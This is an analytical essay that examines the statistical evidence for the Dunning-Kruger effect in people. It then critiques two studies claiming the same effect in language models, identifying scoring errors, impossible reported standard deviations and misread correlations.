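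This design protects against false positives from luck, but it can hide a real effect because luck still adds error to the ranking. The measured slope equals the real slope multiplied by the reliability of the ranking test. If overconfidence falls by 0.5 points for each point of ability, a ranking test with a reliability of 0.69 will give a slope of −0.35. If the researcher instead splits that test in half to make the two tests, each half has a reliability of only 0.53, and the slope shrinks to −0.26.

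Krueger and Mueller used a second test in this way in 2002 and found no Dunning-Kruger effect. Feld, Sauermann and De Grip (2017), in *Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence*, point out that scores on Krueger and Mueller's two difficult tests correlated at 0.17 and scores on the two easy ones at 0.56. The correlation between two equivalent tests estimates their reliability, and low reliability flattens the measured slope. The analysis would therefore have shown about a sixth of any real slope on the difficult tests and just over half on the easy ones, so its null result is weak evidence against the effect.

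### Using a second score as an instrument

Feld and colleagues recover the full slope by using the second score as an instrumental variable. This is a measure that tracks ability but has no connection with luck on the first test. Their estimate is

slope = covariance of (gap on test 1, score on test 2) / covariance of (score on test 1, score on test 2)

Luck on test 1 affects both the gap and the score on test 1, but not the score on test 2, so it drops out of both covariances. The numerator then equals the real slope times the variance of ability, and the denominator equals the variance of ability. This requires luck on test 2 to be unrelated to ability, to overconfidence and to luck on test 1.

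The three economists tried it on students in a second-year course at Maastricht University. Four weeks before the exam, the students predicted their grades on a scale from 0 to 10, and anyone who came within 0.25 points entered a draw for a €20 voucher. The economists used each student's first-year grade average as the instrument. Among the 67 students with complete data, the slope was −0.77 in the ordinary regression and −0.60 with the instrument, so luck on the exam accounted for about a fifth of the apparent effect.

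Feld and colleagues conclude that the Dunning-Kruger effect exists, though in a weaker form than the usual analysis suggests. Their evidence supports the pattern but does not distinguish the Dunning-Kruger explanation from hedging. A slope of −0.60 means predictions rose by 0.4 grade points for each point of ability, and a *k* of 0.4 at every level of skill gives the same line. The predictions also look like hedging. The lowest was 5.5, which was the pass mark, yet at least a quarter of the students failed. With no predictions below the pass mark, the weakest students were bound to overestimate the most.

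The method can correct too much or too little. It corrects too much if good luck in the first year made some students more confident, which is why Feld and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound. It corrects too little if something temporary, such as an illness, affected both sets of grades, but they judged this unlikely because at least eight months separated the first-year grades from the exam. They also left out a second course because many students in it had the highest possible grade. Good luck cannot raise a grade that is already at the maximum, so luck in that course is not independent of ability.

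People asked for their estimates after a test, rather than before it, know about some of their luck, such as whether they had revised the right topics, and adjust for it. An ordinary regression can then even understate a real effect, because the known luck spreads out the scores without changing anyone's overconfidence. The instrument still works if luck on the second test is unrelated to luck on the first, known or unknown.

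Instead of giving a second test, researchers can divide the slope of the self-estimates by the first test's reliability, because luck reduces that slope from *k* to *k* × reliability. Dividing the slope of the gap in the same way makes the artifact larger. If the reliability is 0.5 and there is no real effect, luck alone gives the gap a slope of −0.5, and dividing by 0.5 doubles it to −1. According to Feld and colleagues, Ehrlinger and colleagues made this mistake in a 2008 paper that Dunning and Kruger co-wrote.

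### Looking for a bend or for wider scatter

Regression to the mean, a shared bias and uniform hedging all produce a straight line in a plot of self-estimates against scores, at least if the scores follow a bell curve. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) therefore ignored the line's slope and looked for departures from straightness.

Two tests can check whether people's insight into their own ability improves with ability. For the Glejser test, the researcher fits a straight line predicting self-estimates from test scores, then correlates the absolute distance of each self-estimate from the line with the scores. If less able people have a vaguer idea of their ability, their self-estimates should scatter more widely and the correlation should be negative. The other test adds a squared term to the regression to check for a curve. If insight is poor at the bottom and improves with ability, self-estimates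 should be nearly flat among low scorers and rise more steeply among high scorers.

In a sample of 929 people who took an intelligence test and rated their own intelligence, the Glejser correlation was −0.05 and the relationship between measured and self-rated intelligence was linear. Gignac and Zajenkowski concluded that the Dunning-Kruger effect is mostly a statistical artifact.

Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, objected to how they converted the self-ratings into IQ scores. Participants marked one of 25 boxes to show how intelligent they were compared with other people, and the researchers scored the boxes from 40 to 160 in steps of 5 IQ points. Hiller thought that someone who marks box 20 probably means "about the 80th percentile", which is an IQ of about 112. The researchers recorded 135, which is the 99th percentile.

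| Box marked | IQ as coded | IQ if the box means a percentile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 60 | 86 |
| 10 | 85 | 95 |
| 13 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 135 | 112 |
| 23 | 150 | 119 |

The original coding understates overestimation among people with low IQs and exaggerates it among people with high IQs. A person with an IQ of 84.5 who marks box 10 overestimates their IQ by half a point under the original coding and by about 11 points under Hiller's. A person with an IQ of 115.5 who marks box 23 overestimates it by 34.5 points under the original coding and by about 4 under Hiller's. Hiller also noticed that the most intelligent participants in this study seemed to overestimate themselves, whereas in most studies they underestimate themselves.

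The objection was sound in principle, but *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect* (2023), the reply to Hiller, reanalysed the data with the suggested coding and again found no evidence for the effect. In a different sample, Dunkel, Nedelec and van der Linden's 2023 replication found a small but statistically significant effect, although they too built an IQ scale out of vague ratings, from "moderately below average" to "extremely above average". Clearer Thinking ran both tests on its own data, and both supported the effect.

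Neither test is decisive, because each can miss a real deficit in self-assessment. If people overestimated themselves by half a point for every point they fell short of a perfect score, the most skilled would be accurate and the least skilled would be badly wrong. The graph would still be a straight line, so the quadratic test would miss the deficit. The Glejser test can miss a group of poor performers who all confidently give the same wrong number, because their answers have very little scatter. Hiller notes that Gignac himself later questioned whether the Glejser test suits this purpose.

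The ends of the scale can also cause false positives in the Glejser test. If someone's true score is 95 and their self-estimates have a standard deviation of 10 points, capping the estimates at 100 reduces it to 7.4. High scorers then appear to estimate their own scores more accurately only because the cap cuts off part of their error.

### Modelling how people judge their own answers

In *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) worked out the shape of curve each explanation predicts, instead of only looking for a bend, and then collected enough data to tell the shapes apart.

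Their starting point is the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, in which the chance of a right answer depends on the difference between a person's ability and the question's difficulty. With an allowance for lucky guesses, it is

*p* = *g* + (1 − *g*) / (1 + exp(difficulty − ability))

where *g* is the chance of guessing correctly, or 0.2 with five options. People do not know for certain which of their answers are right, so Jansen and colleagues added an error rate, ε, the probability of misjudging an answer. The chance that a person believes an answer is right becomes

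(1 − ε) × *p* + ε × (1 − *p*)

At ε = 0 people know exactly which of their answers are right, and at ε = 0.5 they are guessing. If one person's ability is a unit above the difficulty of the questions and another's is a unit below, they get about 79% and 42% of the questions right. If both judge their answers equally well, with ε = 0.4, they will believe they got 56% and 48% right. The 37-point difference in their scores shrinks to 7 points in their estimates.

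In the model, people then use Bayes' rule to combine this evidence with their prior beliefs about their ability, and convert the result into an estimated score. These prior beliefs pull estimates toward the middle even when ε is 0, so a perfectly rational person who scores badly will overestimate their score. This is one reason *k* might be below 1 even if unskilled people have no special lack of insight.

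Jansen and colleagues compared a version of the model in which ε is the same for everybody with one in which ε falls in a straight line as the score rises, which represents the Dunning-Kruger explanation. They recruited participants online and gave them 20 questions on grammar or logical reasoning, as close to Kruger and Dunning's originals as they could get. Excluding people who failed checks on the instructions, rushed or seemed to have taken part twice left 3,515 participants in the grammar study and 3,543 in the logic study. They compared the versions by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which combines a measure of misfit with a penalty for each extra parameter. A lower BIC is better, and a difference of more than 10 conventionally counts as very strong evidence.

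| Study | Error rate in judging one's own answers | BIC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grammar | 0.40 for everyone | 19,303 |
| Grammar | from 0.45 at a score of 0 to 0.35 at a score of 20 | 19,274 |
| Logic | 0.45 for everyone | 19,847 |
| Logic | from 0.50 at a score of 0 to 0.35 at a score of 20 | 19,798 |

The version with a varying error rate won clearly in both studies, but a quartile plot could not have shown this. If the grammar scores follow a bell curve, the bottom quartile averages about 6 out of 20 and the top quartile between 14 and 15. The winning version predicts error rates of 0.42 and 0.38 for these groups, and the other version predicts 0.40 for both. The predictions differ noticeably only at extreme scores, which few people get, so averaging over a quartile hides the difference. When Jansen and colleagues drew the quartile plot anyway, the two versions' predictions were almost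 indistinguishable.

The evidence that error rates differ is strong, but the difference is small. Letting the error rate vary reduced the squared prediction errors by only about 1% in the grammar study and 1.6% in the logic study. In the best-supported version, even a person with a perfect score misjudges about a third of their answers, so nearly everyone is bad at judging their own answers and low scorers are slightly worse.

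Luck may also explain some of the bend. Jansen and colleagues used the observed score as their best approximation of ability, but on a 20-question test with five options per question, someone who guesses every answer will average 4 and often score anywhere from 2 to 6. People who score 2 and 6 may know equally little, so we should not expect their self-estimates to differ. The curve would therefore flatten near the bottom even if everyone had the same error rate.

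In *Rethinking the Dunning-Kruger effect*, Gignac (2024) compared a straight line with a curve that follows the local average of the data, using two samples of about 3,500 people each who had completed tests of grammar and logical reasoning. The largest extra overestimation was 7 to 9 percentile points, and it affected only about 0.2% of participants, or roughly seven people per sample, all of whom had scored at chance. He also estimated that reliability fell to about 0.40 at the extremes, which makes any bend in the curve there hard to interpret.

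### Measuring insight one answer at a time

A single estimate of a total score is a poor measure of insight, because it may be right by luck. Someone who fails to notice three errors and doubts three right answers will report the correct total. In *Skill and self-knowledge*, McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) therefore collected a confidence rating for every answer. Their study was a Registered Report, meaning the journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected the data.

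In the study, 151 students and graduates did puzzles in which they chose the missing piece of a pattern from two options. Their performance on 48 puzzles measured their skill. All other measures came from a separate set of 90 puzzles, each followed by a confidence rating from 1 to 4, so the same lucky guesses could not affect both the skill measure and the others.

They used the answers to calculate *d′*, a measure of how well a person tells the correct piece from the incorrect one. They used the confidence ratings to calculate *meta-d′*, the *d′* that a person with perfect insight would need to produce those ratings. The ratio *meta-d′* / *d′* is metacognitive efficiency. A value of 1 means the person's confidence ratings reflect all the information behind their answers, and a lower value means some of it was lost.

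The ratio is necessary because *meta-d′* is automatically lower when skill is lower. A person who guesses on every puzzle will get half of them right but has no information about which half, so their confidence cannot separate right answers from wrong ones, however good their insight. The same dependence on skill weakens one of Kruger and Dunning's original arguments, which was based on the finding that weaker students graded their classmates' grammar tests less accurately. Grading a grammar test requires knowing grammar, so weaker students would do worse at it even if they judged their own knowledge perfectly.

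McIntosh and colleagues found that *meta-d′* rose with performance, as expected, but efficiency was unrelated to performance. Poor performers were also less confident than good performers. In the researchers' model, almost all of the Dunning-Kruger pattern came from the performance scores themselves. They call this a refutation of the dual-burden account. The evidence is good for this kind of puzzle, but the participants were all current or former university students, and grammar may differ from pattern puzzles in how much doing the task and judging one's performance depend on the same knowledge.

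### Allowing for noise in both measures

The University of Bath announced that the Dunning-Kruger effect may be "the wrong way round", based on the newest contribution, *Talking the talk, not walking the walk* (Dawson and de Meza, 2026). The paper proposes that overconfidence evolved as a signal of ability, because excessive self-belief does less harm to capable people, who are less likely to fail when they act on it. This theory predicts that the most able people will be the most overconfident, and Dawson and de Meza report that result.

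*Why overconfidence so often leads to success in life* (2026), an essay for a general audience, describes the method. It first groups people by their expectations instead of their scores, so that unlucky people no longer collect in the bottom group. It then builds on this to treat the randomness in scores and predictions equally. The method was applied to several thousand participants from a large replication of the original experiments.

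Grouping people by self-estimate replaces one artifact with the opposite one. In the population where everyone overrates their ability by 5 points, suppose self-estimates also contain random error with a standard deviation of 10. The quarter with the highest self-estimates will estimate 78 on average and score 66, so they seem overconfident by 12 points. The quarter with the lowest will estimate 32 on average and score 34, so they seem underconfident by 2.

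An analysis that allows for both kinds of noise avoids this, but it requires an estimate of the noise in each measure. In Jansen and colleagues' grammar data, the conclusion depends on that estimate. Scores had a standard deviation of 3.40 and self-estimates one of 3.91, and the fit of their model implies a correlation of about 0.3 between them. If both measures have the same noise variance, the wider spread of the self-estimates must come from ability, and *k* is about 1.6, so the most able are the most overconfident. But this requires a noise variance of about 9 in the scores, and luck on 20 separate questions cannot contribute more than 5 (20 × 0.5 × 0.5). With a noise variance of 5 in the scores, *k* is about 0.6, which gives the usual pattern of the least able being the most overconfident.

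If a reversal appears under one split of the noise and disappears under another, it is not yet a finding about people. *k* could exceed 1 in these data only if performance varied a lot for reasons other than luck on individual questions, such as tiredness. A second score from the same participants would settle the matter, because researchers could use it to measure directly how noisy the first one is. Feld and colleagues had such a score, and when they corrected for luck, their slope became shallower but did not reverse.

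The same danger exists in medical research, where patients with the worst readings before treatment tend to improve the most whether or not the treatment works. *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* (2025) shows that when the real effect is moderate, the uncorrected slope and a widely known correction can be wrong in opposite directions. It also notes that studies with only two measurements rarely measure the error variance that the analysis depends on.

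### Dunning's replies and the state of the dispute

Dunning has answered the critics several times. *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents* (Dunning, 2022) makes four main points. First, the effect survived in Feld and colleagues' study, which kept luck out of the comparison using a technique that Dunning's own group now uses whenever it can. Second, the effect survived when researchers corrected for unreliable tests. Third, Jansen and colleagues found that poor performers judge their answers less accurately. Fourth, other evidence does not depend on subtracting one score from another. For example, 36 of 95 medical students failed a resuscitation test, but only three of the 36 realised they had failed before they watched a video of themselves, and 17 realised it afterwards. In an October 2025 talk, published as *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (Dunning and Patton, 2026), Dunning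 repeated that critics tend to overlook an established literature on correcting for noise.

The first and third points are fair, within the limits already described. The second rests partly on the reliability correction that Feld and colleagues reject. The resuscitation study shows that people who fail often do not know it, but if nearly every student expected to pass, those who failed would be wrong regardless of their insight.

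Dunning has a better argument in a study of financial questions. When asked what £100 becomes after 20 years at 5% compound interest, some people answer £200 instead of £265 because they add £5 a year. They are confident because they are applying a rule, while people with no rule know that they are guessing. Dunning and two colleagues found in 2013 that the effect is most pronounced when people hold systematic misconceptions of this kind. Noise in the test would not produce that difference. However, a mistaken rule is a more specific cause than a general lack of skill, and it leads to a different prediction, that complete beginners should be less overconfident than people who have learned something wrong.

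Dunning also argues that the pattern is real whatever produces it, and there is now little dispute about that. Luck on the test contributes to the pattern, but it explained less than half of the slope in the best-corrected study. Most of the rest is what we would expect if everyone has only a vague idea of how they did and tends to guess high. It is still unclear whether low performers also have less insight into their performance. Jansen and colleagues found a small difference, Gignac found one only among people scoring at chance, and McIntosh and colleagues found none once they measured insight directly. There is weak evidence that unskilled people overrate themselves mainly because they cannot recognise their errors, and even weaker evidence that skilled people are the most overconfident.

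### What carries over to language models

In his talk, Dunning mentioned chatbots that got 3% of the questions right on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, but reported getting more than 80% right. Luck cannot produce a gap that large, but the gap is not evidence that weak models have less insight than strong ones. The best chatbots at the time got 25% right. If they had also reported 80%, their gap would have been 55 points, compared with 77 for the weakest, only because all of them gave the same number regardless of performance.

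Second-score designs are easy to use with language models, because asking another thousand questions costs little and can be done without fatigue affecting the answers. They matter most when each case has few questions, as in the earlier example of 40 equally hard topics with 25 questions each, where chance alone made a calibrated model look overconfident on half of the topics. If the researcher ranks the topics using those questions and measures the gap between confidence and accuracy on 25 new questions per topic, the expected gap is zero in both halves.

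When each case is a whole model that has answered 1,500 questions, luck barely affects the scores. If the models also differ much in ability, reliability is close to 1 and correcting with a second set of questions changes almost nothing. This makes the correction an easy test to pass, and hedging, a shared bias and the scale's upper limit can all still produce a slope that remains after it.

The second set also has to be independent of the first. When a researcher splits a benchmark, questions that share a passage or a template should stay together, or the same chance effect will influence both halves. Contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, is harder to deal with because a model that has memorised part of a benchmark will score too high on both halves, so neither can be used to correct the other. A second set from a different source, preferably newer than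 the model, is better.

Tests for a bend or for changing scatter work poorly for comparing language models. Jansen and colleagues calculated beforehand that with 4,000 participants per study they would detect the effect a little over 80% of the time. A comparison of ten or twenty models is far too small to detect a bend that slight. Strong models also often score near the ceiling, which alone is likely to make the Glejser test show less scatter among them.

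Measuring insight answer by answer suits language models best, since most experiments already record a confidence for every question. Jansen and colleagues had to infer the error rate ε from people's estimates of their total scores, but an experimenter can ask a model after each answer whether it was right and count its misjudgments. The raw count is misleading because it also depends on the model's accuracy. A model that always replies "yes, that was right" misjudges 10% of its answers if its accuracy is 90%, and 60% if its accuracy is 40%. Neither model has any insight, yet the more accurate one seems to have far more. The experimenter should report two rates instead, the share of right answers that the model accepts and the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Both rates are 100% in this example at either accuracy.

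*Meta-d′* corrects more fully for accuracy, but it needs confidence ratings that vary, so it works poorly for a model that replies "95" to nearly everything. It also assumes that the evidence follows a bell curve and, in its standard form, that each question has two options, which is why McIntosh and colleagues cut their puzzles from four candidates to two. A simpler check is to compare a weak and a strong model on questions chosen so that both get about 70% right, and see which model's confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones. The researcher should match the difficulty on one set of questions and measure confidence on fresh ones from the same sources, because results used to choose questions partly reflect luck.

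## Checking the studies that report a Dunning-Kruger effect in language models

Two recent studies report a Dunning-Kruger effect in language models, and both include enough detail to recalculate the main results. In the study by Ghosh and Panday, the models' confidence hardly varied with their accuracy, which guarantees that the less accurate models look more overconfident. Most of the effect also comes from one model whose scores suggest that the scoring program misread its replies. In *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?*, the main correlation is in the opposite direction from the effect. Neither study shows that weak models are worse than strong ones at judging their own answers, although there is good evidence that models are too confident in their wrong answers.

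### An early study without a clear result

Singh, Devkota and colleagues (2023), in *The Confidence-Competence Gap in Large Language Models*, gave 40 questions on mathematics, logic and common misconceptions to each of nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Before and after answering, each model rated its own performance from 1 to 10 and also rated it in comparison with others.

GPT-4 answered 25 questions correctly, the most of any model, and LLaMA-13B, a small model from Meta, answered 9, the fewest. After answering, GPT-4 rated its performance at 8.9 on average on a ten-point scale, and LLaMA-13B rated its own at 7.7. The ratings differed by only 1.2 points, while accuracy differed by 40 percentage points. Singh and colleagues saw parallels with the Dunning-Kruger effect but concluded that they had no solid evidence of it.

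In the study, Claude 2's average confidence rating after answering ten logic questions from the law school admission test was 0.00, below the scale's minimum of 1. Singh and colleagues noticed the low value and mentioned a possible computational error. They also describe Claude 2 as expressing a lack of training for such questions, so the zeros may instead stand for refusals. Without those ten ratings, Claude 2's overall average would be 7.2 instead of 5.4, and it would no longer be the least confident of the nine models.

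### Why four models were bound to show the pattern

Ghosh and Panday's March 2026 study is much larger. Its 24,000 trials come from two Google models (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash), Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. Ghosh and Panday report the accuracy, mean confidence and standard deviation in the table below. The other two columns are calculated from theirs.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence | Gap | Reported SD of confidence | Largest possible SD |
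| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9 | 99.5 | 18.6 | 16.1 | 7.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.4 | 86.0 | 10.6 | 41.0 | 34.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.9 | 97.9 | 27.0 | 6.8 | 14.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 23.3 | 95.7 | 72.4 | 9.4 | 20.3 |

Kimi K2 had the lowest accuracy and by far the largest gap, which Ghosh and Panday see as a parallel to the human effect. They don't report a correlation across models, but in their table, confidence correlates with accuracy at only −0.08. The gap correlates with accuracy at −0.98, which looks like stronger evidence than it is.

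The first correlation is nearly automatic. When confidence hardly varies, the gap is little more than a constant minus accuracy, so it must fall as accuracy rises. The exact relationship is

correlation of gap with accuracy = (*rq* − 1) / √(1 + *q*² − 2*rq*)

where *r* is the correlation between confidence and accuracy, and *q* is the standard deviation of confidence divided by that of accuracy. (With *q* = 1, this becomes the earlier formula for equal variances.) Across these four models the standard deviations are 6.1 and 26.5 points, so *q* is 0.23. The result then lies between −0.97 and −1 for every possible value of *r*.

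Assigning the four confidence figures to the models in any order would give a correlation at least that strong, even if the most accurate model were the most confident and the least accurate were the least confident. With four models, any correlation stronger than −0.95 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so every order would give a significant result. The 24,000 answers make the estimate of each model's accuracy more precise, but they don't help here because the claim compares only four models.

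Ghosh and Panday also write that the better-performing models showed progressively better calibration, but their table contradicts this. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate model, yet its expected calibration error was 0.185, compared with 0.122 for the less accurate Claude Haiku 4.5. Among the three models other than Kimi K2, the one with the smallest gap ranked second in accuracy. The evidence for a Dunning-Kruger pattern therefore depends on whether Kimi K2 really got only 23.3% of the questions right.

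### A score far below guessing

The breakdown by question set suggests that it didn't. MMLU contains exam questions from 57 subjects, ARC contains school science questions, and TriviaQA contains questions that the model answers briefly in its own words. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text. *Enhancing Inference Efficiency of Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a man being pulled on a water ski. In one of the four possible endings, he is in a boat with three other people.

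| Question set | Score from guessing (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kimi K2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 25 | 82.1 | 80.1 | 62.0 | 39.3 |
| ARC | about 25 | 92.0 | 92.6 | 88.3 | 43.6 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 89.4 | 82.9 | 76.0 | 6.6 |
| TriviaQA | near 0 | 60.3 | 45.9 | 57.2 | 3.9 |

On HellaSwag, Kimi K2 got about 99 of 1,500 questions right. A model that knew nothing and picked endings at random would get about 375 (25%), with a standard deviation of 17, so neither ignorance nor bad luck can explain the score. To score this far below chance, a model must either avoid right answers or give answers that the scoring program does not credit.

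Much smaller models do far better on this test. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes an unrelated model with a similar name, lists HellaSwag scores of about 85% to 88% for open models with 32 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025), a Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 73%. Evaluators often score HellaSwag by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the four endings, so those scores may not depend on a program reading a written reply. That difference matters because reading the replies is the step most likely to have failed.

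Two kinds of failure could explain Kimi K2's low score. Ghosh and Panday allowed each model up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning. If Kimi K2 often reached that limit before giving a final answer, and the program counted those replies as wrong, its score would fall sharply. The program may also have misread the answers that Kimi K2 did give. Suppose a model numbers the endings from 1 to 4 while the answer key numbers them from 0 to 3. Every right answer then counts as wrong, and a model with a true accuracy of 80% scores about 5%. The other three models scored normally in the same experiment, so the fault would have to lie in something particular to Kimi K2's replies.

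If Kimi K2 scored 6.6% on HellaSwag because the program could read only some of its replies, at least 74% of the replies had no usable answer. The program would have read 26% of them if Kimi K2 did no better than guessing on the replies it could read, and a smaller share if Kimi K2 did better. Ghosh and Panday do not report how many replies their program failed to read.

The TriviaQA score is suspicious for a different reason. A model can lack the knowledge to score above 3.9% on a test without answer options, but Kimi K2 is not known for poor factual knowledge. Its reasoning version, Kimi K2 Thinking, ranked above smaller models for accuracy on *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, a firm that evaluates language models. Ghosh and Panday describe the Kimi K2 they tested as a reasoning model too.

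If Kimi K2's true accuracy was 80%, its gap between confidence and accuracy was about 16 points, smaller than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and the Dunning-Kruger pattern disappears. Nobody can know the true figure without the raw replies. With them, a researcher could check the scoring in about an hour by counting the replies that the scoring program could not read, then reading 50 that it marked wrong despite high confidence. Each right answer marked wrong lowers a model's measured accuracy and makes the model look more overconfident, so the model that looks most overconfident in a study is also the most likely to have a scoring fault. Researchers should therefore check every model this way before calculating any gap.

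TriviaQA may have a milder form of this fault for every model. Scoring programs often compare a written answer with a list of accepted ones and reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. Across the three multiple-choice sets, Claude Haiku 4.5's mean confidence and accuracy were both 85.2%. All of its overall overconfidence came from TriviaQA, where its mean confidence was 88.2% and its accuracy was 45.9%. It may really have been overconfident on trivia, but checking a sample of its rejected answers would show how much of the 42-point gap came from the scoring.

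### Standard deviations that the scale does not allow

The confidence figures also contain errors. For any number *x* between 0 and 100, *x*² is at most 100*x*. The mean of the squares is therefore at most 100 times the mean, *m*. The variance equals the mean of the squares minus *m*², which gives

largest possible SD = √(*m* × (100 − *m*))

For a given mean, the standard deviation of confidence ratings on a 0 to 100 scale is largest when every rating is either 0 or 100. With a mean of 86.0, it can be at most 34.7, but Ghosh and Panday report 41.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5. With a mean of 99.5, it can be at most 7.1, but they report 16.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rounding in the published means is far too small to explain these differences. Either some recorded ratings were outside the scale, or someone miscalculated or miscopied a mean or a standard deviation.

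A few bad values can do this. If Gemini 2.5 Pro reported 99 or 100 every other time, one value of about 1,350 among its 6,000 replies would raise the standard deviation to 16. For example, a program that looks for the first number after a certain word might pick up a year from the question. The correlations between confidence and correctness fit this explanation. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the ordinary correlation is 0.011, while the rank correlation, which large outliers hardly affect, is 0.090. Ghosh and Panday use the ordinary correlation to suggest that this model's confidence is essentially unrelated to its correctness. The rank correlation shows a weak relationship, about half as strong as in the other three models.

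The impossible standard deviation for Claude Haiku 4.5 matters more, because Ghosh and Panday take it as a sign that the model adjusts its confidence to the difficulty of the question. They also compare the model's underconfidence on HellaSwag (74.0% confidence, 82.9% accuracy) to the humility of human experts. The high standard deviation and the underconfidence could both come from faulty data. If the model usually reported about 92, but the program failed to find a number in a fifth of the replies and stored a 0 for each, the mean would be about 74. Some zeros could also be real, because the instructions defined 0 as "completely uncertain". A histogram of the confidences would show any spike at 0 or values above 100.

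The check needs only a mean, a standard deviation and the two ends of the scale, so a reader can apply it to almost any published rating. For a scale from *a* to *b* and a mean of *m*, the limit on the standard deviation is √((*m* − *a*)(*b* − *m*)). Passing the check is only weak evidence that the reported numbers are correct, because most errors produce values within the limit.

The finding that holds up in Ghosh and Panday's study is that the Gemini models' confidence barely varied between question sets. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average confidence stayed between 98.4% and 99.9% on all four sets, while its accuracy ranged from 60.3% to 92.0%. A few stray values would not change this pattern, although strict scoring on TriviaQA might have exaggerated the range in accuracy.

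### Relative confidence in the study of code models

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?*, from October 2025, covers six models and 37 programming languages. The researchers turned a public collection of code into multiple-choice questions, with 90 questions for the rarest language and up to 1,000 for common ones. They looked for the effect between models, and also within a model by comparing languages it handled well with languages it handled badly.

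They measured confidence in two ways. For absolute confidence, a model gave a number from 0 to 1 with each answer. For relative confidence, it saw two questions at a time and chose the one it was more confident of answering correctly. The researchers converted these choices into scores with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. Every question starts at 1,000 points. When the model prefers one question to another, the first "wins" and its rating rises, while the loser's falls. They also used TrueSkill, a similar system. Finally, they rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1:

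relative confidence = (rating − lowest rating) / (highest rating − lowest rating)

People who are poor at putting a number on their confidence can still know which of two questions is easier for them, and the same may be true of models. But pairwise choices don't show how confident a model is overall. Suppose three questions end up with ratings of 850, 1,000 and 1,150. Rescaling these so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1 gives relative confidences of 0, 0.5 and 1. A model that is 97%, 98% and 99% sure of its answers could produce these ratings, and so could one that is 10%, 20% and 30% sure.

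Subtracting accuracy from such a score produces a meaningless gap. In a standard Elo system, the winner gains what the loser loses, so the average rating stays at 1,000. If the ratings spread about equally far above and below that, the average relative confidence is 0.5 for every model, whatever its ability. A model with 40% accuracy then seems overconfident by 10 points, and one with 85% accuracy seems underconfident by 35. The researchers found that the line for relative confidence crossed the line for actual performance and suggested that strong models may become underconfident, but the rescaling alone could produce that crossing.

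The ratings may also be noisy. The Elo formula printed in the appendix uses 400 both to scale the difference between two ratings and to set the size of each adjustment. One comparison between equally rated questions would then move each by 200 points, whereas chess federations use adjustments at most a tenth as large. The researchers averaged over ten repetitions, which would reduce the noise somewhat.

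### A correlation with the wrong sign

The study's methods section defines overconfidence in the usual way, as perceived performance minus actual performance. The results tables instead define overestimation as absolute confidence minus relative confidence, which doesn't include actual performance. This quantity has a rank correlation of 0.775 with actual performance, so it tends to be larger for better performers, the opposite of the Dunning-Kruger pattern.

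At one point the researchers notice that the correlation is positive, and they conclude that absolute confidence becomes less reliable as performance improves. Elsewhere they treat the same correlation as the strength of the Dunning-Kruger effect. The comparison between models has a simpler possible explanation. If relative confidence averages about 0.5 for every model, then absolute minus relative confidence is just absolute confidence minus a constant, and the positive correlation would mean that more accurate models report higher confidence, as they should.

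The same doubt applies to the study's finding about specialised models. After the researchers trained models on a single programming language, the correlation rose to 0.921, and they concluded that specialisation strengthens the effect. The rise could equally mean that the models' absolute confidence followed their performance more closely after training. The researchers use another table to argue that models are more overconfident in rare languages, but they correlated a language's rarity with perceived performance, not with the gap between perceived and actual performance.

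One table also has a reporting error. It gives the same three correlations (0.775, 0.640 and 0.592) across the 37 languages and across the six models, with p-values identical to four digits. The results for models cannot be right. With six models and no ties, a rank correlation equals 1 minus a multiple of 2/35, so it can be 0.771 or 0.829 but not 0.775. The p-value for 0.775 would also be about 0.07 with six data points, but the table gives about 0.00000002, which fits 37. The table most likely repeats the results for languages. The same three correlations appear again for the untrained models in the specialisation experiment, which used a different set of questions and only eight languages.

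Because six models is a small sample, the researchers also created more participants by giving the models different personas, sampling repeated answers at a temperature of 0.75, and writing ten paraphrases of the prompt. All three methods gave positive correlations of a similar size, which the researchers took as confirmation. The highest was 0.821, for repeated sampling.

Repeated samples from one model are a poor test of a claim about skill, because every sample has the same skill. With the usual gap measure, which subtracts the score, luck alone would create the pattern, as it did for the 40 equally hard topics. The study's unusual measure avoids this artifact because it does not subtract the score, but as a result it does not measure overestimation. Personas have a similar weakness. A model told to act as a beginner may give worse answers than it could, or report lower confidence, and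 its behaviour then reflects descriptions of beginners in its training text.

The study's graphs, which use the ordinary gap, show more overconfidence in languages where the models did badly, such as COBOL and Prolog. The pattern may well be real. Luck is a minor factor, since even 90 questions give a standard deviation of only about 5 points in accuracy. But the graphs would look the same if confidence simply fell less than accuracy from one language to the next, as it did for people in the hard-easy effect. The researchers leave open whether the effect is purely statistical, and they did not test its cause.

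### Why the overconfidence still matters

A user of these models might reasonably object that the source of the pattern makes no difference. If a model reports 99% confidence in answers that are right 60% of the time, a company that sends only low-confidence answers to a human reviewer will miss most of the errors. Ghosh and Panday make this point about confidence thresholds, and it holds even if their figures for Kimi K2 are wrong. Knowing the pattern is also useful because, if all models report about 95% confidence, a user should trust that number less when it comes from a weak model.

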